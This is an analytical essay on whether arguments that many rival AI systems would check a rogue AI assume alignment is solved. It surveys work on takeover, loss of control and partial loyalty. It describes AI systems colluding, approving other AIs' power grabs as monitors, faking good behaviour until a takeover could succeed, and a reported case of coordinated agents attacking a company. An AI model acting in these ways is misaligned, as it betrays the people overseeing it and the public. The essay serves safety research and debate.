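# Do multipolar AI safety arguments assume that alignment is already solved?

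## The balance-of-power argument and what it asks of AI systems

AI safety researchers use the word *takeover* for an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. One reason many people doubt this could happen comes from international politics. They expect rival companies and governments to own many powerful AI systems, so that if one system turns on humanity, the others will stop it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described this as "my good AI against your bad AI" (*Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun on AGI, open source and a metaphor*, 2025).

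This balance-of-power argument applies to a *multipolar* world, in which many actors or AI systems hold comparable power. In a *unipolar* world, one of them holds decisive power and the others cannot balance it. Critics bring a *circularity charge* against the argument. They say that if most AI systems will reliably take humanity's side, somebody must already have worked out how to build systems that do. Whether the charge is correct depends on what the balancing systems would have to do and how reliably they would have to do it.

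### Takeover, rogue AI and principals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, treats takeover as the far end of a range of misbehaviour. An AI might also resist shutdown, lie about its abilities or motives, tamper with its own training, escape from its developer's computers, or help other AIs do these things. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it behaves like this and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. The balance-of-power argument must also cover stolen and misused systems, so it is more useful here to define a rogue AI slightly more widely, as a system that acts against its principals and seeks power, whether it has its own goals or follows a malicious person's orders.

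Carlsmith prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different motives could instead go rogue separately, keep fighting and trading with one another, and still end up holding all the power between them. Rivalry among AI systems therefore doesn't protect people by itself, since a balance of power between warring rogue AIs may exclude people.

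A *principal* is a person or organisation that an AI system is meant to serve. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a typical account. It defines principals as those whose instructions the model should weigh and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. The model should also care about third parties' interests, but it need not follow their instructions.

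In this debate, *alignment* means that a system reliably tries to do what its principals intend, which is a more modest goal than sharing human values. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks AI systems for "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. Such a system follows its specification to the letter where the specification is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit as a jury of ordinary people would read it. Barak accepts that it would never do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged a missile alert to be false and went against protocol. One reader replied that care for people is still worth training for, because some wishes are much harder to put into words than others, and a system that only follows words will neglect the harder ones.

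Under the modest definition, an aligned system is only as good as its principals, and Barak grants that somebody could write a specification that amounts to "do maximum harm". He answers that other AIs would contain the resulting system. On his view, then, people would need a balance of power even if every developer had mastered alignment.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

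1. Many AI systems of comparable power exist.
2. A rogue AI, or a group of them, controls only a small part of the total.
3. Enough of the rest oppose it.
4. Therefore the takeover attempt fails.

The first two premises assume that relative power is what matters. Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. Two hundred years ago, a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is a poor pariah state. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about guns. Inventing one does not make you very powerful if other people could have guns too. The ability needed for a takeover therefore rises with the general level of technology.

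Either premise could turn out false. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model a race in which the first sufficiently capable AI tries to disable every rival before the rivals can protect themselves. The outcome is unipolar if preparing the attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. With a typical lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is practically certain in the model. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its probability falls to about 0.3%. These inputs are only illustrations, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that lags will be long and that defence will be slower than attack. In their model, either condition is enough to make the outcome unipolar, though they think multipolar outcomes are safer.

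The circularity objection is to premise 3, that enough of the rest oppose the rogue AI. It applies even if the first two premises hold and the world stays multipolar and the rogue AI is small. Both "enough" and "oppose" are vague. Another participant in the same forum discussion pointed out that every later AI must either avoid catastrophic misalignment or be stopped by the AIs that already exist, so much depends on whether those earlier AIs are aligned enough for people to use them for this purpose.

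Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the balance-of-power argument may require fairly little alignment. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. If a large population survives, roughly a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and they would rather have those advocates than depend on a single system. Humans might also survive as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. The thought experiment works only if the aligned tenth is strong enough to affect the outcome, which they acknowledge when they refer to a "critical mass". They also concede that humans could become civilian casualties in a prolonged war among the AI systems.

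### A world of 1,000 units

Suppose all the AI capacity in the world comes in 1,000 equal units, and ten of them turn hostile. The other 990 belong to many different owners. Barak suggests a similar simplification, measuring intelligence in units of compute, or processing power, and dividing the compute into attackers, defenders and a neutral remainder used to make money.

The *hostile share*, m, is the fraction of AI systems that attack, here 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. The *aligned share*, a, is the fraction that defend, and the *neutral share*, n, is the rest, so a + n + m = 1. A *defender* is an AI system that people use to detect or block what a rogue AI does, or to repair the damage. A *neutral AI* neither joins the rogue nor works against it, so a perfectly loyal accounting program is neutral until somebody gives it defensive work. The aligned share can therefore be much smaller than the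 share of well-behaved systems.

The argument also depends on the *defence cost ratio*, k, which is the number of units of defending capacity needed to offset one unit of attacking capacity. If k is 1, ten defending units offset the ten hostile units, and if k is 20, it takes two hundred. Barak expects the ratio to be finite, but he does not expect attackers and defenders to gain equally from intelligence.

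The picture makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because it treats the units as independent. In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith points out that copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment, and that some correlation plausibly persists across successive generations of models and across companies that use similar training techniques. If five models fill the 1,000 units in equal parts, units may turn hostile in blocks of 200 rather than ten at a time. This is *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together from one shared cause.

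### What the other 990 units might do

When the ten hostile units make their move, each of the others can join them, stand aside, report what it sees or fight back.

Joining the rogue side requires no alignment. Carlsmith thinks an AI might join because it shares the rogue's long-term goals or because it strikes a deal that serves its own. Each unit that joins weakens the balance-of-power argument, since it strengthens the attack and leaves fewer possible opponents. If a hundred of the 990 join, the rogue side has eleven times its original strength.

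Standing aside requires *non-participation*, meaning that a system refuses to help a takeover, whether or not it does anything to stop it. A system could meet this standard while caring nothing for its principals. It might expect the attempt to fail, or be content enough with its present situation. In a small-scale example from 2026, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The other 500 or so did not. This is weak evidence about their motives, since the swarm's leaders were handing out jobs and some agents were running short of computing budget.

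Reporting requires more, because the system must recognise what the rogue is doing and tell a human the truth about it. Carlsmith describes a failure in which an AI assigned to monitor another sees it grabbing power and approves anyway. But a reporting system needs no weapons and little authority. Barak, who thinks detection matters more than prevention, borrows the computer scientist Butler Lampson's remark that a house's alarm, rather than its lock, protects it from burglary. Someone must still act on the reports, and if all 990 units report but none can act, human institutions have to stop the rogue.

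Fighting back is the most demanding. A defender has to tell the rogue from a legitimate system, keep working while the rogue tries to deceive it, and hold enough access to shut things down, the same access a would-be rogue wants. Developers are wary of letting models take on this role on their own initiative. Anthropic tells Claude to keep a strong prior towards conventional behaviour and, when something looks wrong, to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action by itself. Its reasons apply fairly well to a conflict between AIs. The model may lack context, it may be the target of a deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention, and its errors can repeat across many conversations. A model that followed this guidance would refuse to join a takeover and would probably report one. Under ordinary conditions it would fight only on instruction from its principals, so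 the "good AI" in the slogan also depends on good humans noticing the threat in time and telling it to act.

None of this requires every unit to be perfect. *Loose loyalty*, where a system serves its principals most of the time but has lapses, might be enough for some of these roles but dangerous in others. Developers also face an *alignment tax*, the capability, money or time they give up to make a system aligned. In a competitive world, owners who refuse this tax may end up with more of the 1,000 units than owners who accept it.

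### Karnofsky's doubt

In Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), the argument comes up naturally and quickly runs into premise 3. Karnofsky wants to show that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone, without being much cleverer than people. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running it takes about 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The hardware used for training could then run the AI for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or some 300 million years, enough for several hundred million copies to run for about a year each. He puts that at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earn any money to rent more machines.

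He then raises the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop anyone from bringing down civilisation. He calls this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new military technology. But if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, he does not see how a balance of power helps. The outcome then depends, in his view, on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. In the 1,000-unit world, he therefore counts the units by their loyalties, regardless of who owns them.

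The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it is conditional. Karnofsky asks his readers to suppose that humans consistently build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the question of why the systems would do so to other essays. This makes premise 3 false by stipulation. He addresses how the AIs would coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggests, among other things, that they could open email accounts and write to each other. People who trust in the balance of power assume the opposite, that most AIs will stay loyal when it counts, and often give no more support for their assumption.

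One point in Karnofsky's scenario holds even if his supposition is too strong. Like a population before a revolution, his AIs mostly behave themselves until they see a real chance of winning together. If disloyal systems act this way, good conduct in quiet times is poor evidence about which of the 990 units would fight, and an observer who counts them beforehand may count far too many.

Carlsmith's view is more mixed. He thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single AI that can overpower everyone else, and his optimism on this point "rests crucially" on the labour of other powerful AIs. But he also finds that reliance frightening, because the AIs that serve as a check might team up against humans, or each might decide separately to stop working for the people who instruct it. He calls the situation "quite dire" in either case. Premise 3 assumes that these same AIs are loyal.

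## The charge that the argument is circular

Karnofsky doubts whether enough AI systems would oppose a rogue, and critics turn this doubt into a dilemma. If the other AI systems are aligned, then developers already know how to build powerful AI that reliably does what its principals intend, which was the hard problem. If they are not aligned, people have no particular reason to expect their help. They might stand aside, defeat the rogue and keep the gains for themselves, or side with it. Either way, having many AIs seems to make no difference. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* reports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that people cannot survive powerful AI simply by making sure that many equally strong systems exist.

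### The charge in print

The exchange goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether sharing their work with everyone would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

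Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) appeared the same month. Alexander complained that everyone in the interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. He argued that if Dr. Evil did manage to use one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because control by anybody at all is more than people have a right to expect.

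His reason is the control problem, the difficulty of getting a powerful AI to do what its makers want and of correcting it when it doesn't. Google Maps has a fairly simple job, but after years of work by good engineers it still occasionally sends a driver towards a cliff. Google then patches the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch. It might also work out that nobody intended its odd goal, and keep the goal anyway.

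Altman's analogy overlooks that nobody had to discover a technique for making most humans decent enough to oppose a Dr. Evil, whereas somebody does have to discover one for AI. The analogy may also rest on a biased sample, because the societies and markets people see are the ones that reached some sort of balance, and the losers have disappeared. Guam, for example, has lost most of its forest bird species, and most start-ups fail.

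Alexander thought the balance-of-power argument was sometimes right. If AI improves slowly from below human level to above it, he wrote, there will probably be many roughly equal systems that people can adjust until they cooperate, and OpenAI's plan then makes the most sense. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. People would then have no time to test the early system properly, and good behaviour in the cow-level version would be weak evidence that the superhuman one would behave well.

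He closes by weighing a world of hard takeoff and difficult control against one of slow takeoff and no control problem. He leaves out slow takeoff with difficult control, where several companies keep pace with one another and none can make its systems fully reliable. The balance-of-power argument matters most in that case, because there are many AIs and their loyalty is in question.

Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of the worry in an email quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Sutskever wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though he favoured sharing in the short term to help with recruitment.

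Yann LeCun faced a more direct version of the charge. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that developers would design AI to be like a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job. One critic replied that this implies either that someone will solve alignment in time or that the problem never existed, and that LeCun had not explained how to build such an employee. The critic also doubted the analogy, because dictators often start out in staff positions.

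LeCun explained his reasoning further in an early 2024 interview with TIME, saying that people set the goals of AI systems, that building in a drive to dominate would be stupid, and that nobody would buy the result. Earlier in the interview he had proposed using good AI against bad AI when people misuse open models, and he gave the same answer for a human who deliberately programs in a drive to dominate. He then extended this answer to systems that behave badly "either by bad design or deliberately", and compared the good AIs to police or armies.

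LeCun openly asserts alignment as a separate claim, supported by commercial reasons, rather than deriving it from the balance of power. Those reasons are decent grounds for ruling out an assistant that visibly bullies its owner, but weaker grounds for ruling out one that behaves well before it is sold and has a goal that neither the buyer nor the developer can see.

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answers the claim that if everyone had a highly capable AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. His first objection is that an owner's good intentions may not carry over to the AI. Suppose a developer gives a system a main goal, G, and an approximate safety specification in ordinary language, S. If the system can easily achieve G under every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem.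 If it can't, it has a reason to look for readings that satisfy the wording of S but not its intent, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes.

This matters especially for defenders. An AI fighting a capable rogue AI has a hard goal and works under pressure, so it is more likely than an accounting program to meet cases where G and S differ. Its owner could learn little about how it would behave in those cases from its good record on easy tasks.

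Bengio's other objection is separate from the charge of circularity. Even if most AIs are good, a minority of rogues may choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. They could secretly develop a biological weapon and release it all at once, while defenders struggle to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate to use a pathogen because it may infect their own side, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI trying to eliminate humanity.

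### What "solved" could mean

Critics say the balance-of-power argument assumes that alignment is solved. "Alignment is solved" can mean at least three things, and the charge is much stronger on some of these meanings than on others.

- *A method exists.* Somebody knows how to build a powerful AI that is aligned.
- *Most developers use the method.* The systems that hold most of the world's AI capacity are aligned, and some others are not.
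- *Every system is aligned.* Nobody anywhere runs a powerful AI that fails to serve its principals.

A method for building safe AI could exist while nearly all AI capacity ran on something else. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Bengio discussed his "Scientist AI" proposal, which starts from an honest predictor. He believes that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Some critics doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice. Others say that frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the approach may arrive too late to matter. This second objection would apply even if the method worked perfectly.

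Alexander gives a reason why careful developers could end up in the minority even though everyone knows how to be careful. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. The extra testing is an alignment tax on Dr. Good, so Dr. Amoral has less work to do and wins any fair race.

Getting from most systems to every system is harder still. A developer can skip the method, and someone can retrain an open model, whose parameters anyone may download, to remove its restraints. Bengio points out that developers cannot fix newly discovered weaknesses in such a model once they have released it.

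On the first meaning, alignment is solved when every system is aligned. If the balance-of-power argument needed this, the charge would be mostly right. No AI would be pursuing its own goals against its principals, so the other AIs would have no such AI to stop. Anyone who offered the argument as a reason to worry less about alignment would have assumed total success at alignment. The balance would still have the use Barak sees for it, because one of the perfectly aligned systems could belong to Dr. Evil, the man Altman was asked about.

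The usual version of the argument needs most developers to have used the method. A critic may fairly reject this big assumption, but it does not make the argument circular. The premise is that most AI capacity is aligned, and the conclusion is that people are safe from the part that isn't. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, as Alexander's opening fable about nuclear weapons shows. In it, the elites of the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from Model T car parts, and that usually destroys a hemisphere when it fails. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Even if almost every household had been careful, the outcome would have been the same, because neighbours cannot counter the explosion after it happens.

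To reach the conclusion, then, a proponent has to add claims about how much damage a rogue could do before anyone reacted and how much capacity it would take to stop it. These claims are substantive and could be false. If they are true, the argument makes progress, because it requires only enough systems to be aligned, rather than all of them. In the 1,000-unit world where it takes 20 units to stop each rogue unit, the 790 units that neither attack nor defend would only have to stay out of the conflict.

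If alignment is solved only in the sense that a method exists, the argument is not circular either, but it is incomplete, because somebody still has to apply the method to the systems that will do the defending.

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two questions. The first is whether developers can build powerful AI that doesn't turn on them, and the second is what happens when somebody builds one that does. The balance-of-power argument addresses the second question, and its strength depends on where the rogue AI came from.

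A malicious developer is the easiest case for proponents. If Dr. Evil deliberately builds a dangerous AI, his choice is almost no evidence about whether other developers' systems are loyal. Much the same is true of a careless developer who skips precautions that most others take. But if Dr. Amoral's approach wins the market, careless developers are no longer the exception.

The worst case for proponents is a rogue AI from a careful developer who did everything right. Its existence is evidence that other AIs built with similar methods may also be disloyal. The premise that those AIs are loyal therefore loses support just when people need them as defenders. The charge of circularity does real damage here, although "circular" is a slightly odd word for the problem.

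LeCun accepts that alignment takes work. He told TIME to expect "a long, arduous process" of building more powerful systems with guardrails that make them reliable and safe. He and his critics disagree about whether that process will succeed before the systems become dangerous. A balance of power cannot settle that disagreement and can only make some of the failures along the way survivable.

### Partial alignment

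The dilemma leaves out cases between "aligned" and "not aligned". Some AI systems might be aligned while others are not, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of a population in which a tenth is on humanity's side. Or every system might be mostly but not perfectly loyal. In both cases people would still have defenders, even though alignment had not been solved.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the gap could matter. Suppose the chance of full alignment is 0.3, of partial alignment 0.5 and of failure 0.2. With full alignment, people avoid a takeover with probability 0.9, whether the world has one dominant AI or many. With partial alignment, that probability is 0.2 with one dominant AI and 0.5 with many, and with failed alignment it is zero in both cases.

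| Alignment outcome | Chance | Safety with one AI | Safety with many | Contribution, one AI | Contribution, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Failed | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The many-AI world is safer by 0.15, and the whole gain comes from the partial case. More generally, if full and failed alignment play out the same way in both worlds, the gain is

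P(partial) × (safety with many − safety with one).

With these numbers, the gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. For a critic who thinks alignment is all or nothing, P(partial) is zero, so there is no gain and the dilemma holds. The multipolar argument works only if partial alignment is fairly likely and many partly aligned systems are safer than one.

If one AI holds decisive power, a single lapse at the wrong moment may be disastrous, because nothing else is strong enough to correct it. With many AIs, another system might notice the lapse, refuse to help or tell a human. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post associated with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, draws an analogy with the seL4 microkernel, a small core for an operating system. seL4 gives each component access only to what it needs for its task, and mathematicians have proved that the components stay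 isolated from one another. An attacker who breaks one component therefore gains little, so the whole system is hard to break even though each part is breakable.

The post also argues that one central organisation would usually put less effort into attacking its own systems to find flaws than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. If that's right, it is a reason to expect more than 0.2 from a world with many AIs, and it doesn't assume that the AIs are loyal.

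The analogy with seL4 is limited. Unlike software components, AI agents could notice that they have interests in common and send each other messages about how to defeat the isolation, and nobody has a proof like seL4's for a network of them. The post concedes that many AIs also bring their own dangers, including a continuous risk that one of them attempts a takeover and the spread of tools for biological and cyber attacks. Those dangers could push the figure for many AIs below the figure for one. If people's chance in the partial case were 0.1 with many AIs, the total would fall to 0.32, and the single AI would be safer.

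The gain could also be lost if the many AIs are copies of a few models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, then about ten minds decide almost everything. He added that nobody currently gets to choose the values of those minds, because alignment is unsolved. Millions of agents with different owners could then behave much like the single AI in the table's one-AI column.

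The table also holds the chances of alignment fixed, which may make the many-AI world look better than it is, because racing is one way to get many AIs. If Dr. Amoral's competition cuts the chance of full alignment from 0.3 to 0.2 and the chance of partial alignment from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of failure rises to 0.4. The many-AI total is then 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 for a single AI without the race. Someone could therefore accept every safety figure in the table and still see little to gain from encouraging more developers to compete.

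### When every AI obeys its owner

Some people who take AI risk seriously think instead that developers may well solve alignment, at least in the modest sense of making AI follow its principals' instructions, but that a world with many such systems could still end in catastrophe.

In their scenario, the first human-level AIs obey their owners. Nobody uses them to stop others from building more, because that would take sabotage and permanent surveillance and might start a nuclear war. AIs that can improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners. Eventually one owner tells an AI to hide, build its own factories underground or off the planet, improve itself and take over. Every owner can see this coming, so each has a reason to move early. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody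 did. Here there are many players and only one round, so nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards.

The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has an independent 1% chance per year of launching such an attempt, and that every attempt succeeds. With n owners, the chance of getting through ten years without an attempt is 0.99<sup>10n</sup>, which is about 74% for three owners, 40% for nine, and 5% for thirty.

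Both assumptions can be disputed. In an ordinary deterrence story, each owner becomes less likely to attack as the number of owners rises, because an aggressor would face all the others at once. The nuclear standoff has held so far with nine armed states. It also isn't clear that every attack would succeed. Biology may favour the attacker, but other domains may not, and in those the first to strike wouldn't automatically win.

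Another objection is that the scenario contradicts itself. A first attack strong enough to win permanently must also be strong enough to prevent anyone from building rivals. But then an early leader could have done the same thing at the start, and the scenario depends on that being too difficult. The reply is that an act can be possible and still be slow, bloody and frightening to the people who would have to order it. They might put it off until it had become worse, or until someone less scrupulous did it first.

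The owners would also have superhuman advisers. If the AIs can easily see that a winner-take-all contest ends in disaster for everyone, an obedient AI should say so when its owner proposes one. This is probably the most encouraging objection, though governments have sometimes gone to war despite good advice. Even people who hold the worry accept that a handful of governments with obedient AIs might keep the peace for a while. They doubt that the peace would last indefinitely without methods of coordination that nobody has yet thought of, and they hope for an early agreement to stop further development and share the benefits widely.

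Bengio draws a related distinction between the alignment problem and the coordination problem, his term for the politics of who builds and controls AI. He writes that solving alignment would not be absolutely necessary with perfect coordination, because humanity could decline to run dangerous experiments. With alignment but no coordination, people could still use AI to destroy democracy or dominate one another. If he is right, proponents need more than solved alignment, even on a generous reading of "solved".

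The worry also changes the totals in the illustration. In the table, both worlds have a safety of 0.9 under full alignment. If conflict among owners lowers that to 0.6 in the many-AI world and nothing else changes, the many-AI total drops from 0.52 to 0.43, which is still higher than the other world's 0.37. If conflict lowers safety under full alignment to 0.4, the two worlds are equally safe.

Optimism about alignment then works against the balance-of-power argument. Someone who gives full alignment a 0.7 chance, partial alignment 0.2 and failure 0.1, and who accepts the figure of 0.6, would score the single-AI world at 0.67 and the many-AI world at 0.52. They might still prefer many AIs because the owner of a single dominant AI could impose one set of values on everyone, a danger that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists but the table omits. But that argument is about who should hold power,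 and it needs a different defence from the claim that other AIs will stop a rogue AI.

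## AI systems that are mostly but not perfectly loyal

A balance of power could help most when AI systems are partially aligned, and proponents usually compare this case to human institutions. Armies still fight despite deserters, police forces still catch burglars although some officers take bribes, and large firms still deliver their goods although some employees pad their expenses. On this view, AI systems need only be about as loyal as the people in these institutions, because the rest of the organisation makes up for occasional lapses.

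The comparison with human institutions is fair, but those institutions rely on more than loyalty. They audit accounts, require two signatures on large payments and punish the people they catch. A general doesn't need every soldier to be devoted to the state, as long as mutineers are usually few, other soldiers notice them, and would-be mutineers know this. So the claim about AI is that many imperfect systems, with a good deal of checking, can do the job that critics think requires perfect alignment.

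### Barak's nines

Barak's standard of robust reasonable compliance comes from the same way of thinking. He wants AI systems to treat their specifications as a good professional treats a code of conduct. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he points out that nobody aligns a country or a corporation by deriving its conduct from one or two axioms. American law fills hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle its contradictions. People also manage corporations without fully understanding them, by holding them to regulations and contracts.

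The "reasonable" part rules out clever misreadings. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants AI systems that are smart enough to spot such a reading and reasonable enough not to act on it. The "robust" part means that a system keeps complying even when an adversary writes some of its input. A defender would especially need this, since much of what it reads could come from the rogue AI.

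For high-stakes uses, Barak thinks developers should be able to get compliance to any number of "nines", where 99.9% is three nines. He compares this to commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines. The industry took about 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of a hundred. AI developers won't have 50 years, and they have no single outcome to count, as airlines can count safe landings.

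Barak says that nobody today knows how to reach this standard. If the balance-of-power argument needed seven nines from every system, critics could fairly say that it assumes something nobody is close to achieving. Proponents of loose loyalty therefore have to show that the argument works with a large number of systems that have fewer nines each.

### Scattered and concentrated lapses

Other AI systems can sometimes absorb the failures of mostly loyal ones, if those failures are *scattered lapses* that occur independently. Suppose each unit in the 1,000-unit world has a 1% chance of misbehaving at any given moment, independently of the others. On average, only ten units misbehave at once, and the chance that more than thirty do is less than one in ten million. Checking reduces the risk further. If three independent reviewers each miss one bad action in a hundred, all three miss the same one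 only once in a million times.

A unit might instead behave perfectly except when a takeover could succeed, which might happen once in a million tasks. It would behave well on 99.9999% of tasks, lapsing ten thousand times less often than a unit whose lapses are scattered. Any test based on ordinary work would rank it as far more trustworthy, but it would fail every time its loyalty mattered. Coups are a human example of these *concentrated lapses*. Salvador Allende appointed Augusto Pinochet head of the Chilean army in August 1973, in part because Pinochet seemed loyal to the constitution, and Pinochet overthrew him less than three weeks later.

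Additional testing gives only limited assurance. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Establishing 99.9999% reliability at that confidence level would take about three million trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

A mostly loyal AI's lapses might be concentrated in takeover attempts because it is waiting for its chance, like the AIs Karnofsky describes. It might also have no plan and simply handle strange situations badly, and a takeover attempt is a very strange situation. These problems need different remedies, because testers can find confusion by staging strange situations, but a plotting system may recognise the test and behave well.

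### Why loyalty might break as capability grows

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect lapses in loyalty to cluster rather than occur at random. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, roughly, that current methods produce AI systems with many strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training, and that the world such a system would most like is worthless to humans. In their view, a superintelligent system could take over and build that world, so it would.

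In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that today's systems behave oddly only in rare cases. They take the oddities as evidence that a system is pursuing something other than what its makers intended, and they think this matters more as the system gains options. Nearly all the food in a modern shop would be extreme by our ancestors' standards, and a superintelligence would similarly face constant choices unlike anything in its training. If this is right, a system that lapses 1% of the time could come to lapse in most of the choices that matter without any change in its drives.

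Yudkowsky also argues that greater intelligence will correct a system's beliefs but not its values. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, which reveal the mistake. But reality "doesn't 'hit back'", in a phrase Carlsmith quotes from him, when a system's values fit the test cases and diverge from human values everywhere else. In his list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky also worries that a fast gain in capability could simultaneously break many of the properties that alignment depends on. A multipolar world would then be fairly safe while its AIs were mediocre, but the balance among them would fail at about the time people came to depend on it.

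In an earlier essay, Carlsmith asks whether this reasoning also applies to people. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness, and negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Human loyalty may also hold only in a familiar range of situations, which has mostly gone untested because nobody has had that much power. This gives some support to proponents of a multipolar world, in which rivals keep each system away from such extremes. But the systems' loyalty would then depend on the balance of power, and the argument had relied on their loyalty to produce that balance.

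### Carlsmith on safe motivations

Carlsmith's main reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, came out in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He says that he speaks only for himself. He finds it plausible that current methods produce strange drives, and he accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong values would make a worthless world. But he argues that developers need only a system that follows instructions safely, meaning without going rogue, and not one whose values would produce a good world under such extreme optimisation.

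Such a system would reject certain actions instead of trying to bring about certain outcomes. An honest person of this kind refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five later. Someone trying to minimise their total number of lies would tell the first one. Likewise, a system that minimised rogue behaviour in the world might have a reason to seize power to prevent it, while a system that rejects rogue actions as they come up has no such reason.

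Carlsmith thinks that motivations of this kind tolerate error. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in all its training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two honest people's concepts of honesty probably differ in the same way, yet one can still trust both people in a situation that is new to them. He also points out that image classifiers usually label ordinary new pictures correctly, even though researchers can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, which no human would do. Recognising an unfamiliar cat is also easier than finding the most catlike image possible, and he thinks that refusing rogue actions is more like recognising the cat.

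Carlsmith finds a gap in his opponents' argument. A system with strange drives will behave strangely on some inputs, but this leads to catastrophe only if the system tries to seize power on what he calls *dangerous inputs*, situations that give it a real opportunity to go rogue. Plenty of strange behaviour would merely be useless. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable argument that a slight error in a system's habit of refusing rogue actions would probably make it seek power.

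In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith also disputes this argument, replying that wanting more is not enough to make a system attempt a takeover. The system may be fairly content with its legitimate options, averse to the particular acts a takeover requires, or afraid of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares largely assume that a takeover would be easy, but it might not be in a multipolar world, where capable opponents raise the chance of failure even for a system with weak scruples.

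Carlsmith's hope for the near future resembles the loose-loyalty reply. If later systems follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots do, he expects that some copies may go rogue on especially weird inputs, and that people could call on the great majority of the others to deal with them. This depends on the lapses being scattered, so it fails if all the copies meet the same weird input at once, such as a war that a rogue AI is winning.

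He acknowledges several ways this could go wrong. Like Bengio, he worries about loopholes, since a system that refuses to lie might still find a way to gain power without lying. The refusal must also be strong enough to hold under pressure, but not so strong that the system is too timid to be useful. Most seriously, if a system is faking good behaviour, its behaviour in tests does not show how it will respond to dangerous inputs.

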